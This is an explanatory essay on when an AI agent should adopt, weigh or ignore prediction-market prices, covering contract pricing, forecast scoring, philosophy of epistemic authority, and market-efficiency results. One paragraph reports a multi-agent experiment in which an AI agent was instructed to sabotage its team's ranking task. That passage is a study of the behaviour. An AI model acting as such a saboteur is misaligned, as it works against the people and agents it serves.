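# When AI agents should defer to market prices over their own reasoning

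## Market prices, forecasts and what it means for an agent to defer

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on whether stated events will happen, and readers commonly take a contract's price as the event's probability. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that looks things up, reasons and acts for a user. It can fetch the market price in a second. It can also estimate the probability itself from the evidence, and the two numbers often differ.

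Suppose an agent handles shipping for a small importer, and the government may impose a tariff on the importer's goods by 1 March. Sending the next container early costs an extra $7,000, and a container that arrives after the tariff costs an extra $10,000, so shipping early is worthwhile only if the tariff is more than 70% likely. The agent reads the draft order, the court filings and the news, and estimates 80%. A contract on the same tariff trades at 62 cents. Using its own estimate, the agent expects waiting to cost $8,000 on average, so it should ship now. If it defers to the market price, the expected cost of waiting falls to $6,200, so it should wait.

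### How an event contract gets its price

The contract in this example is an event contract, which pays 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys at 62 cents gains 38 cents if the tariff comes and loses 62 cents if it does not. For a trader who puts the probability at p, the expected profit per contract is p − 0.62 dollars, or 18 cents at the agent's 80%. Anyone who thinks the tariff is more than 62% likely therefore has a reason to buy, anyone who thinks it is less likely has a reason to sell, and the price moves until the two sides roughly balance. This is why the price is usually read as a probability. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* gives the example of a "yes" contract at 40 cents, which is meant to represent a 40% chance. A probability read from a price in this way is called the market-implied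 probability. It may need correcting, because fees, the cost of tying up money and traders' attitudes to risk can all keep a price away from the probability.

Exchanges also offer the opposite contract, a "no" that pays $1 if the event does not happen. One "yes" and one "no" together always pay $1, so buying "no" at 38 cents is the same bet as selling "yes" at 62. The exchange creates new contracts when a "yes" buyer and a "no" buyer put up the full dollar between them. It holds the money until resolution, the official settling of the contract under its written rules. The importer's agent should check those rules, because if they count a tariff that the government has announced but does not yet collect, the contract covers a slightly different event from the one that costs the importer $10,000.

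On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading prediction markets, prices come from an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose the best offer to buy (the bid) is 61 cents and the best offer to sell (the ask) is 63. Analysts usually take the midpoint, 62 cents, as the probability, although nobody is offering to trade at that price (Asterisk, 2026). Suppose a trader then buys 1,500 contracts when sellers are offering 500 at 63 cents, 800 at 64 and 2,000 at 66. The order costs $959, uses up the first two offers and part of the third, and leaves the best ask at 66. If the bid stays at 61, the midpoint rises to 63.5 cents. With a tenth as many contracts on offer at each price, a $96 order would have the same effect. A market where trades that small move the price is called a thin market.

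An automated market maker removes the need for a waiting counterparty. A program quotes a price at all times, trades at it with anyone, and shifts the quote by a formula after each trade. The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. If traders have bought Y yes contracts and N no contracts from the program, the price of a yes is

p = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)),

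where b is a constant that the market's sponsor chooses. Rearranging gives ln(p/(1−p)) = (Y − N)/b. The left side is the log odds of p, a scale that comes up again below, and each extra yes contract raises it by the same step, 1/b. With b at 1,000, moving the price from 62 to 80 cents takes 897 contracts and costs $642. With b at 100 it costs $64. A sponsor who wants a price that is hard to push has to pay for it, since the most the program can lose is b × ln 2 in a market that opens at 50 cents, or $693 in the larger case.

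Prices in ordinary financial markets also imply probabilities. A futures contract on the US central bank's policy rate, for example, settles at 100 minus the average rate over a month. Suppose the rate is 4.00% and the only possibilities are no change and a quarter-point cut before the month begins. If the future trades at 96.10, it implies an average rate of 3.90%, so the implied chance of a cut is (4.00 − 3.90) / 0.25, or 40%. The difference between two option prices can also imply a probability. If the right to buy a share at $100 costs $4.20 and the right to buy it at $101 costs $3.90, a trader can buy the first and sell the second for a net 30 cents. The position returns $1 if the share ends at $101 or more and nothing if it ends at $100 or less, which makes it very nearly an event contract priced at 30 cents. In some areas, prediction markets overlap heavily with these older markets.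 Among the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts that help people interpret economic news, Asterisk found 85% of the volume in US interest-rate markets, where futures and professional economists already supply forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

One tariff cannot show whether 80% or 62% was the better number. Judging a forecaster takes many questions, and a few standard measures.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If 200 contracts traded at 70 cents and about 140 of the events happened, prices at that level were well calibrated. If 156 happened, the prices were eight cents too low. Calibration alone is a weak test. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

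The Brier score also rewards forecasts that distinguish wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If the tariff comes, the agent's 80% scores (1 − 0.80)² = 0.04 and the market's 62% scores (1 − 0.62)² = 0.144. If it does not come, the scores are 0.64 and 0.384. The agent's forecast is therefore better by 0.104 if the tariff comes and worse by 0.256 if it does not, so it does better on average only if events of this kind happen more than 71% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts.

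The Brier skill score compares a forecaster directly with the market. It is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the market's, so a positive value means the forecaster did better. Suppose an agent faces ten questions like the tariff one, and for each it estimates 80% while the market price is 62 cents. If eight of the ten events happen, the agent's Brier score is 0.160 and the market's is 0.192, for a skill score of 0.17. If seven happen, the scores are 0.220 and 0.216, and the skill score is −0.02. A single event changes which of them scores better, which is a good reason to distrust any comparison between an agent and a market over a few dozen questions.

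Log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), put probabilities on a scale without ends. Fifty percent sits at zero.

| Probability | Log odds | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 62% | 0.49 | 0.144 | 0.384 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.003 | 0.903 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.000 | 0.980 |

The scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence can be added on it. Suppose the agent starts from the market's 62%, which is 0.49 on this scale, and then finds a memo that is twice as likely to exist if the tariff is coming as if it is not. The agent adds ln 2, or 0.69, and gets 1.18, which converts back to 77%. To go from 62% to 80%, it would need evidence about two and a half times as likely if the tariff is coming as if it is not. The traders must also not have used that evidence already. If they read the same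 memo last week, the price already reflects it, and the agent would be counting it twice.

### Ignoring, weighing and adopting a price

With both numbers in hand, the agent can ignore the price and act on 80%. It can weigh the price together with its own estimate. Or it can defer, which means adopting 62% as its own probability. A simple formula covers all of this: multiply the price's log odds by a weight w, multiply the agent's own log odds by 1 − w, and add. At w = 0 the agent ignores the price, and at w = 1 it defers. At one half it lands on 72%, which is just enough to ship the container early. Once the price gets more than about 60% of the weight, the answer drops below 70% and the container waits. (Averaging is only one way to weigh. An agent that adds fresh evidence to the price, as with the memo, can end up above both of the numbers it started with.)

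An agent defers to a market price if it would use the price even when its own estimate differed. Suppose an agent estimates a probability of 62% from the court filings and then finds the contract trading at 62 cents. It has agreed with the price without deferring to it. Had the contract been trading at 45 cents, an agent that defers would have used 45%. The timing of the estimate matters for the same reason. A blind forecast, which the agent makes before it sees the price, can be compared with the price afterwards. An estimate made after seeing the price may already be influenced by it, and it is hard to tell by how much.

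An agent that defers to the market takes only the probability from it. The $7,000 and the $10,000 are still the importer's own figures, whatever the contract trades at. Deferring also gives the agent no reason to trade, because at a probability of 62%, a 62-cent contract has an expected profit of zero.

### Where agents meet prices now

An agent can defer to a market price only if people are trading on its question, and trading on prediction markets has grown sharply over the past year. Pew Research Center put combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket at under $5 billion in September 2025 and about $24 billion in April 2026. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) reports that it then rose from $26 billion to $53 billion over those two months. Volume across the sector reached a record $123.6 billion in October, according to a count by the venture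 firm a16z, an investor in Kalshi, summarised in *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (Basis Desk, 2026). *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (Everything-PR, 2026), a trade-press comparison that relies on the data site DeFi Rate, puts that month's volume at $98.15 billion on Kalshi and $14.77 billion on Polymarket's US exchange.

These headline figures are notional, meaning they count every contract at its full dollar, whatever the buyer paid. Traders paid $22.7 billion in cash in October, or about 18 cents per contract. The gap is largest for parlays, which Kalshi calls "combos". A parlay bundles several outcomes and pays only if all of them happen, so it can sell for a fraction of a cent. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that long-shot parlays made up 38% of the volume on a record $3.01 billion Saturday in September, on stakes of $4.1 million, or roughly a third of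 a cent per dollar of volume. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) put parlays at about $68 billion of Kalshi's $142 billion in volume for the whole third quarter.

Most of this volume is in sport, though the share depends on the month and on how parlays are counted. From July 2024 to spring 2026, Pew Research Center attributed 80% of Kalshi's volume to sports and 39% of Polymarket's, excluding its small US exchange. Sport made up 70% to 85% of volume across the two platforms during the 2026 football World Cup, then fell to about 60% on Kalshi and 50% on Polymarket, according to The Block's *World Cup 2026 prediction markets topped $20 billion*. *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026) reports that on the weekend of 12–13 September, after the American football season had begun,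 single sports contracts made up 29% of Kalshi's volume and parlays 61%. Most of Sunday's parlay volume included at least one football outcome.

Elections look small beside that. Trading on the 2026 US midterms came to $2.7 billion over the whole cycle, by the figures of Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, which is less than Kalshi's volume on that one Saturday. (The 2028 presidential race had already drawn $3.1 billion.)

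a16z crypto's *Charts* suggests that the boom has reached the questions an agent is likely to ask, since weekly volume outside sports grew from around $200 million in July 2025 to $3.6 billion in one week of the World Cup. An essay in *Asterisk* applied a stricter test and found that, of some 194,000 markets up to March 2026, only 6,797 looked capable of informing anyone's decision. Its author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, and so has an interest in a less encouraging answer. Together those 6,797 markets drew about $466 million a month, no more than in late 2024, with a median of $42,000 per market. The two counts cover different months and categories, so both can be right. But an agent with an ordinary question will typically find a market near the median, and total volume is a poor guide to how much trading that market gets. The importer is better served than most, since the same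 essay counts 196 markets on tariff policy with $144 million in volume.

Prices also reach agents that never visit an exchange. News outlets increasingly cite Polymarket, as Asterisk points out, so an agent that searches the news to make its own estimate may come across the price, and its forecast is no longer blind to the market. In July 2026 OpenAI began showing Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches inside ChatGPT. *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes a display with a "Source: Kalshi" label and no way to place a bet. With such a label, users can at least see where the number came from. If a chatbot gave the same price in its own words without a source, users couldn't tell whether it had deferred to the market or reasoned its way to the number.

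In September 2026, the investing app Public introduced a product that lets AI agents trade Kalshi's event contracts or use their prices as signals for the rest of a portfolio. According to *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the user first describes a strategy, such as one based on a central bank decision, a regulatory approval or a company's quarterly shipments. The agent turns the description into rules and shows them as a visual plan. Once the user approves, the rules run as fixed code, which can send an alert when the odds change or trade automatically. The agent cannot trade outside the conditions the user chose.

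Having the user approve a trading rule before code runs it protects the user against trades nobody asked for. It also means that the choice between ignoring, weighing and adopting a price is made when the user approves the rule. Suppose the rule is to sell airline shares whenever a recession contract passes 50 cents. With no other condition, the code will sell at 51 cents whether a thousand traders moved the price there or one person did so with a single order in a quiet hour.

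## Whether a price is evidence to weigh or an authority to follow

An agent that estimates a probability of 80% and sees a market price of 62 cents is in much the same position as a patient who has read up on an illness and then hears a different diagnosis from the doctor. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, mostly over whether the patient's own reasons should still count once the doctor has given a diagnosis.

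### Replacing reasons or adding to them

On the preemption view, an agent that treats a price as an authority should not weigh it against its own reasons. Joseph Raz developed the view for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. She holds that the fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons" for or against believing it. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022) divides the view into two demands. The layperson should adopt the authority's belief, including its degree of confidence, and should base that belief only on the fact that the authority holds it. Zagzebski also requires "content-independence." A review of her book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains that if the authority had believed something else, the layperson would have had reason to believe that instead. An agent that treats the tariff contract as an authority would therefore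 have to accept a price of 8 cents as readily as one of 62.

On the total-evidence view, the layperson weighs the authority's belief, which is often very strong evidence, along with the rest of their evidence. Jennifer Lackey, who thinks of experts as advisers, holds that preemption is never the right response. Jäger allows it in some cases, such as when the layperson is clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable. An agent can end up at 62% on either view. But if it then learns that traders have never seen one of its documents, it can give that document more weight only if it weighed the price alongside its own evidence instead of letting the price replace its reasons.

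Zagzebski's main argument, which goes back to Raz, is about track records. Suppose a source answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an agent answers 65% correctly, their mistakes are independent, and yes and no are equally often the correct answer. They disagree on 41% of the questions, and the source is right on 68% of those. Whenever the agent overrules the source, it is probably replacing a right answer with a wrong one, so it does best by never overruling. Raz concluded that complete preemption is the only way to bring one's rate of mistakes down to the authority's.

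The argument assumes that the agent can't tell its good disagreements from its bad ones. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot worked out a route that crossed one point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and got into his plane without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed. But the instructor may never have considered the trainee's reasons, some of which may have been good. A trainee who knew of a storm the instructor had not heard about would have been wrong to obey.

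The argument is also about which answer is right, but the importer needs a probability. The agent's own opinion never changes which answer it should give, but it can still change the importer's decision. With the same figures, yes is correct 88% of the time when the source and the agent both answer yes, and 68% of the time when the source answers yes and the agent answers no. The agent should go with the source's yes in both cases, but an importer who ships early only above 70% should ship early in the first case and wait in the second.

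Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, give a better argument for a limited form of preemption. They treat an authority's belief as an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence but not a reason to think its conclusion false. For example, someone who learns that a wall is under red light should stop trusting that it looks red, though the wall may still be red. A doctor's opinion about a patient's symptoms probably comes from a better evaluation of those same symptoms, so the patient should rely on it and not count their own amateur reading as further evidence.

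How well this carries over to a market depends on whether traders have evaluated the agent's evidence. They have probably evaluated a court filing that has been public for a week if the contract trades heavily. They have not read an email in which the importer's supplier mentions that customs officers have started asking for new paperwork, so the price can't reflect a better evaluation of that email than the agent's.

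Constantin and Grundmann make an exception for questions that the layperson can check at least as well as the authority. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear night and sees nothing. They say the question has then left the astronomer's domain of expertise. Jäger rightly finds this odd, because by the same reasoning the astronomer would also lose authority when the layperson does see the comet. But the oddity makes little difference to an agent. If the government publishes the tariff at nine o'clock and the contract still trades at 62 cents a minute later, the agent should believe the government's notice, whether or not the question has left the market's domain of expertise.

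Another defence of preemption does not apply to prices. Arnon Keren argues that when someone tells us something, they invite our trust, and that trusting them means lowering our guard and setting our own reasons aside. No one invites our trust through a price. A price is only the point where buyers and sellers balance, so there may be no trader who believes the number the agent would adopt.

Outrageous verdicts are another problem for deferring to an authority. Zagzebski's own example is a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Thomas Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that outrageousness alone is not enough reason to reject an expert's judgment, since some outrageous expert judgments are true. He proposes that laypeople use checks that require no expertise, such as whether other authorities disagree or whether the expert has made a logical mistake. An agent can apply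 both checks to prices. It can compare prices on two exchanges, or notice that the prices of contracts on five candidates for one office add up to $1.30, without forming any view of who will win.

Weighing a source's advice as evidence also offers some protection when the source is unreliable. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) uses the distinction between evidence and authority to classify conversations among AI agents. In one of its experiments, teams working on a survival ranking exercise included a saboteur, which was given the worst possible ranking and told to make the team do worse. The teams did almost as well as they had without the saboteur, apparently because the majority filtered out its advice. If the other agents had treated the saboteur as an authority, they would have ended up with the worst possible ranking.

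### When the price and the agent both come to 70%

Agreement is harder for the preemption view to handle than disagreement, as Jäger argued in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). Suppose a contract on whether a court will block a merger trades at 70 cents, and courts block half of all mergers of this kind. Before seeing the price, the agent also forecast 70%. What should it believe after seeing the price?

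Suppose first that the traders have relied on the expert testimony and the agent on unrelated evidence, the judge's past rulings. Of every 100 mergers that courts block, 70 have testimony this damaging, and of every 100 that courts allow, 30 do. The same figures hold for the judge's record. If the two pieces of evidence are independent within each group, both turn up in 49 of the 100 blocked mergers (70% of 70) and in 9 of the 100 allowed ones (30% of 30). So when both are present, the court blocks the merger in 49 cases out of 58, or about 85%. Log odds give the same answer, since 70% is 0.847 on that scale and twice that, 1.695, converts back to about 85%.

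If the agent has only read the same testimony as the traders, it has learned nothing they did not know, and the answer stays at 70%. If half of its evidence, measured in log odds, is already in the price, the agent adds only the other half and gets 78%.

The general rule for independent evidence is

log odds of the answer = log odds of the price + log odds of the agent's forecast − log odds of the base rate.

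The last term is zero here because the base rate is 50%, but it can matter a great deal at other base rates. If courts blocked 90% of such mergers, and the market price and the agent's estimate were both 70%, then the traders and the agent would each have found evidence *against* a block, and the combined answer would be 38%. A weighted average of 70% and 70% is always 70%, so averaging cannot produce 85% or 38%. Averaging is meant for forecasters who share much of their evidence but make different errors in reading it, and choosing the weights takes some care.

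The preemption view gives 70% in every version of the story, which is wrong whenever the agent has new evidence. Katherine Dormandy makes a similar, more general argument. In Jäger's summary, she holds that an authority's belief and one's own reason together support a conclusion better than the authority's belief alone, provided that the two are consistent, are logically independent and do not make each other less likely. But those conditions are too weak. The price and the agent's copy of the testimony are logically independent, since either could exist without the other, and they make each other more likely. The copy still adds nothing if traders have used it properly. The agent needs to know whether its evidence would change the probability for someone who already had the price.

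Preemptionists warn about this when they accuse their opponents of double counting. Jäger answers that "the expert believes it, partly because of this evidence" is a different reason from the evidence itself, so an agent should be able to use both. The two reasons are different, but they can carry the same information. An agent that weighs everything correctly will sometimes find that its own evidence adds nothing once it has the price. It then reaches the same belief as it would under the preemption view, but it has to examine its evidence to know that the evidence adds nothing.

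### Better information and better judgment

A source can deserve deference because it has more information or because it is better at working out what the information implies. The philosopher Ned Hall calls someone with more information a database expert and someone with better judgment an analyst expert. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, draws the same distinction using a weather forecaster. He defers to both her information and her judgment when she is sober and has all the data, but if she is dead drunk, he has no reason to trust her conclusions even though she still has the data.

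A market price is better evidence of what traders know than of how well they reason. The traders in a tariff contract might include a customs lawyer, a steel buyer and someone whose cousin works at the ministry. Each can profit from a fact without telling anyone, and their trades move the price. Traders who misread the evidence lose money and others can bet against them, but this takes time, and a bad trader with a new deposit moves the price as far as a good one with the same sum.

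Whether the relevant information is public or private helps an agent decide which of its disagreements with a price to take seriously. If everything relevant is public and the agent has read it all, traders have little information that the agent lacks, and the remaining disagreement comes from judgment. Either side could have the better judgment, and only a record of settled questions can show which does. If the important facts are private, the agent can reason well from the public ones and still do worse than traders who know the private ones. If the agent is the one with a private fact, it has the advantage and should start from the price and adjust for what it knows.

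### The formal rules for deferring

Haim Gaifman gave deference its standard mathematical form in 1988. A person defers to a source about an event H if

P(H | the source's probability for H is x) = x

for every x. The rule concerns what the agent would believe on learning the number, so an agent can satisfy it before looking at any price.

Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, distinguishes deferring to each of a source's probabilities from deferring to all of them at once. An example from Gaifman, restated here in prices, shows how the two can differ. Three candidates, 1, 2 and 3, are equally likely to win. Contracts on the eventual winner and on the next candidate in the circle, where 1 follows 3, trade at 50 cents each, and the remaining contract trades at zero. An agent that sees only candidate 1's price of 50 cents should adopt 50%, because the contract trades at that price if either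 candidate 1 or candidate 3 is going to win. An agent that sees all three prices can tell who will win, so it should not adopt them as its probabilities. Gallow proves that the two forms of deference differ only in circular arrangements of this kind, and thinks that philosophers can ignore the difference.

Gallow's condition on evidence, which follows David Lewis, is more useful in practice. Evidence is admissible if the person should keep deferring after learning it. For an agent reading a tariff price, a week-old court filing is usually admissible because traders have had access to it too, but the supplier's email isn't.

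Elga gives the rule for inadmissible evidence. Suppose he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who does not know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should not adopt 5%. He should adopt the probability she *would* give if she knew about the seeding. In symbols, where P′ is her probability function and X is his extra information,

P(H | she has P′) = P′(H | X).

Elga calls someone he treats in this way a guru, and someone whose stated probability he adopts unchanged an expert. He thinks both are rare. For example, if a trusted forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy.

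An agent with private evidence cannot leave the whole question to a market. The price gives P′(H), but the rule calls for P′(H | X), the probability the market would give if traders also had the agent's evidence X. To get from one to the other, the agent has to judge how much more likely X would be if the event were coming than if it were not, given everything traders already know. The factor of two for the memo in the earlier tariff example was the agent's own judgment of this ratio. If traders have already heard rumours of the memo, the right factor is smaller than two, possibly much smaller.

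Gaifman's rule is also stricter than an agent needs. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a person defers to a source when, for any decision, they would rather use the source's probabilities than their own. It proves that this is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust. For a single event, Total Trust implies that someone who learns only that the source's probability is at least t should be at least t confident, and likewise for at most t. The full condition covers estimates of any quantity. Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the source to be at least as accurate as oneself on every reasonable measure, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) directly proves the version of this result that covers all quantities at once.

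One of their examples shows why the weaker condition matters for prices. It has four equally likely situations. In one, the contract trades at 100 cents and the tariff comes. In two, it trades at 60 cents, and the tariff comes in only one of them. In the last, it trades at zero and there is no tariff. When the price is 60 cents, the chance of a tariff is 50%, so an agent that adopts 60% is making a mistake. If the importer must choose between shipping early for $5,500 and risking a $10,000 tariff, shipping early saves money on average only when the chance of a tariff is above 55%.

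| How the importer decides | Total cost over the four situations |
|---|---|
| Ignores the price, uses 50%, always waits | $20,000 |
| Takes the price at face value, ships early at 60 and 100 cents | $16,500 |
| Reads 60 cents as 50%, ships early only at 100 cents | $15,500 |

An agent does better to take the price at face value than to ignore it, and better still to correct it first. The LessWrong post *local trust* makes the same point with a forecaster, Alice, who is overconfident when she gives 75% but still makes better decisions than one would make oneself. A price can therefore deserve more weight than the agent's own estimate even when the agent shouldn't adopt it as its probability.

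Total Trust also gives a quick test for when an agent should not leave the decision to the price. Suppose the agent has seen a signed copy of the tariff order, is 90% confident, and expects the contract to trade between 50 and 75 cents. Learning that the price is at most 75 cents would leave it at 90%, which breaks the condition. It should still look at the price, since a price of 20 cents would be a reason to wonder whether the order is genuine.

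### Why honest people cannot agree to disagree

Economists have also asked whether rational people with different information can go on disagreeing. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people can't disagree about the probability of an event, even if they keep their evidence private, when they start from the same prior probabilities, update correctly on what they learn, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for the event. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

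The proof starts from the fact that Ann's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, each containing states she cannot tell apart. Bob's information divides them differently. Let M be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and is made up both of whole cells of Ann's and of whole cells of Bob's. Anything that is common knowledge between them must be true throughout M. So if it is common knowledge that Ann's probability for an event is 80%, it must be 80% in each of her cells inside M. The event's probability within M is a weighted average over those cells, so it is also 80%. If it is also common knowledge that Bob's probability is 62%, the same argument makes the event's probability within M 62%. But Ann and Bob share a prior, which gives the event only one probability within M, so their probabilities must be equal.

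The theorem doesn't guarantee that the shared estimate is a good one. Suppose Ann sees the result of one fair coin toss, Bob sees the result of another, and each estimates the probability that the two match. Each says 50%, both know it, and repeating their estimates would never change them. If they told each other what they saw, they would know the answer. Even honest and perfectly rational people can therefore exchange estimates without sharing all the relevant information they have.

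The theorem applies less strongly to a market, because a price is not one person's probability and the traders don't know that an importer's agent has arrived at 80%, so the two estimates are not common knowledge. But the agent should still be able to explain why it disagrees with the price. If it has taken the price into account and is still 18 points away, it has evidence that is not in the price, it started from different assumptions, or someone has made a mistake. An agent that can't say which of these is true has no good reason to stay at 80%.

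### Why anyone takes the other side

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended Aumann's reasoning to trade in 1982. They considered traders who dislike risk, interpret evidence in the same way, and have already made every trade worth making for other reasons, such as insurance. Each trader then receives some private information. Milgrom and Stokey proved that this information alone cannot lead to a new trade if it is common knowledge that everyone involved is willing.

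For a simple bet, the argument follows the same steps as Aumann's. The buyer must expect at least to break even in each of the buyer's cells inside M, and therefore on average over M. The same holds for the seller. Whatever one gains the other loses, so their average gains over M add up to zero. Since neither average can be negative, both must be zero, and people who dislike risk don't take a bet on which they expect to gain nothing. Informally, when someone offers to buy at 62 cents, a rational seller wonders what the buyer has found out.

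Prices can move in this model even though nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey showed that the new price can be so informative that each trader's private information adds nothing to it. This result nearly proves the preemption view for a market in which nobody has a reason to trade.

People trade in real markets, so at least one of the assumptions fails. Some traders are hedging, as the importer could by buying tariff contracts to offset part of the $10,000 loss. Some start from different beliefs, and many bet on football because they enjoy it. Their money makes it worthwhile for well-informed traders to trade. But their orders also move the price for reasons unrelated to whether the event will happen, so an agent cannot treat every price movement as new information about the event.

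### Why a price cannot contain everything

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that when information costs money, a price cannot reflect all of it. If it did, anyone could read the information off the price for free, so nobody would pay to collect it, and the price would have no information to reflect. A market where nobody collects information is also unstable, because the first person to collect some can profit from it.

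Their model finds the point in between. Traders can pay a cost c to learn something about an asset's future value. The supply of the asset also varies at random, which hides part of what informed traders know, so that people who only watch the price can't recover all of it. Traders go on paying for information until those who pay and those who don't are equally well off. With normally distributed values and traders whose aversion to risk is a constant a, that happens when

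(variance left after seeing only the price) / (variance left after buying the information) = e^(2ac).

If ac is 0.05, a trader who relies on the price alone faces about 10.5% more variance than one who paid for information. The gap disappears if information is free. More random trading does not widen the gap as long as some traders buy information and others don't. It makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it.

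The same logic puts a rough price on ignorance in a small market. Take the automated market maker described earlier, with b at 1,000 and a price of 62 cents. A trader who discovers that the true probability is 80% can push the price to 80 cents, and expects to make about $76 by doing so. With b at 100 the expected profit is under $8. No trader is going to pay a trade lawyer $300 to read the draft order for that, so the price may stay at 62 cents while the order sits on a government website. An agent that can read the order for a few cents is in a different position. (If every agent copied the price instead of reading, there would soon be nothing in it worth copying.)

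Grossman and Stiglitz proved that some costly information is missing from the price, but not that any particular agent has it. The importer's agent has a reasonable claim to information the price lacks when it holds the supplier's email, which arrived free and which no trader could have bought. Its claim is much weaker if it has only read the news more carefully, in a market where thousands of people had money at stake on the same news.

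### A price that no one can profit from may still be wrong

*Inadequate Equilibria*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a price can be wrong even if nobody can make money by correcting it. People often defend prices by assuming the opposite. Economists call a price efficient if an observer cannot predict the average direction in which it will move, so a price can be efficient for an ordinary investor but not for a better-informed one. Yudkowsky calls a price inexploitable if nobody can profit from its error, which is a weaker property. His standard example is housing. Investors may be sure that a town's houses cost too much, but they can't sell houses they don't own, so enthusiastic buyers keep the price too high and the investors can only stay away.

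Yudkowsky's other example is a prediction market. At one point before the 2016 US presidential election, Hillary Clinton stood at 60% on PredictIt and 80% on Betfair, a larger exchange. Buying Clinton for 60 cents on PredictIt and Donald Trump for 20 cents on Betfair would have returned a dollar for 80 cents, whichever of them won. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and limited each bet to $850, and Yudkowsky would also have owed income tax. He calculated that buying Clinton on PredictIt would earn him an expected profit of little more than $30, and decided it wasn't worth the trouble. The two prices could not both be right, but the gap persisted because traders could not make enough profit by closing it.

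Fees and limits can keep traders from correcting a mistaken price. An agent that wants a probability should take this seriously, because it can use what it knows without having to make a profit. "If you're so sure, why aren't you rich?" is a fair question for a trader in a large market with low fees, but not for an agent helping an importer choose a shipping date.

The case for modesty is that this reasoning is too easy to use. An agent that disagrees with a price can almost always find a fee, a limit or thin trading to blame. A fee explains how a mistake could last, but not which number is wrong. The 20-point gap in 2016 was as consistent with Betfair's price being too high as with PredictIt's being too low. Clinton lost, so PredictIt's price, which Yudkowsky had thought was too low and considered buying at, had the better Brier score (0.36 against 0.64, where lower is better). But a single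 election can't settle which exchange's price was more reasonable.

Elga argues that one should give the opinion of an equally good judge the same weight as one's own. Otherwise, when two such judges keep disagreeing, each could assume that the other made most of the mistakes and conclude from the disagreements alone that they are the better judge, which he calls absurd. An agent makes the same mistake if it lists 50 open contracts on which it differs from the price and counts them as 50 errors by the traders, because the list shows only that they disagree.

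Elga admits that equal weight has an uncomfortable consequence. Someone with 99 equally good colleagues would have to give their own careful thinking a weight of one in a hundred, and might as well poll the colleagues instead. A market is close to being such a poll. The consequence is less uncomfortable when the colleagues have all read the same newspaper, because their 99 opinions are then not 99 separate pieces of evidence, and Elga notes that a full account would have to allow for this. It is also less uncomfortable when the agent holds a document that none of them has seen. Modesty gives an agent good reason to distrust a clever argument from public facts, but not to disregard private evidence such as the supplier's email.

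## How to turn a price into a probability

Before an agent adopts a market price or weighs it against its own estimate, it has to work out what probability the price implies. It may need to correct for a contract that covers a slightly different event, a quote that is a day old, or compensation that traders want for tying up their money or taking risk. These corrections are usually small for a heavily traded contract that settles next month. They can be larger than the disagreement between the agent and the market for a contract that settles in two years, or for a crash probability taken from option prices.

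### Does the contract match the question?

An agent should read the resolution rules first, because even an accurate price is little use if the contract covers a different event. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, found that contracts with nearly identical wording can differ in the source that decides the outcome, the cutoff time, and the rules for disputes and other exceptions. In their example, Kalshi and Polymarket both list contracts on New York City's highest temperature, but Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures.

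The rules can also be much narrower than the headline, so a trader can be right about the event in the headline and still lose the bet. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract titled "Will Russia capture Kostyantynivka by August 31?" that was actually about the town's railway station. The main source was a map by the Institute for the Study of War, and a later clarification required the map to keep showing Russian control through its next full daily update.

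When the contract and the question differ, the agent can sometimes adjust the price using its own estimate. Suppose the tariff contract pays out on the announcement alone. If the agent thinks an announced tariff has an 85% chance of taking effect in time, the probability it needs is 0.62 × 0.85, or 53%. The agent has deferred to the market about the announcement but used its own judgment about the collection, on which the traders have no money at stake.

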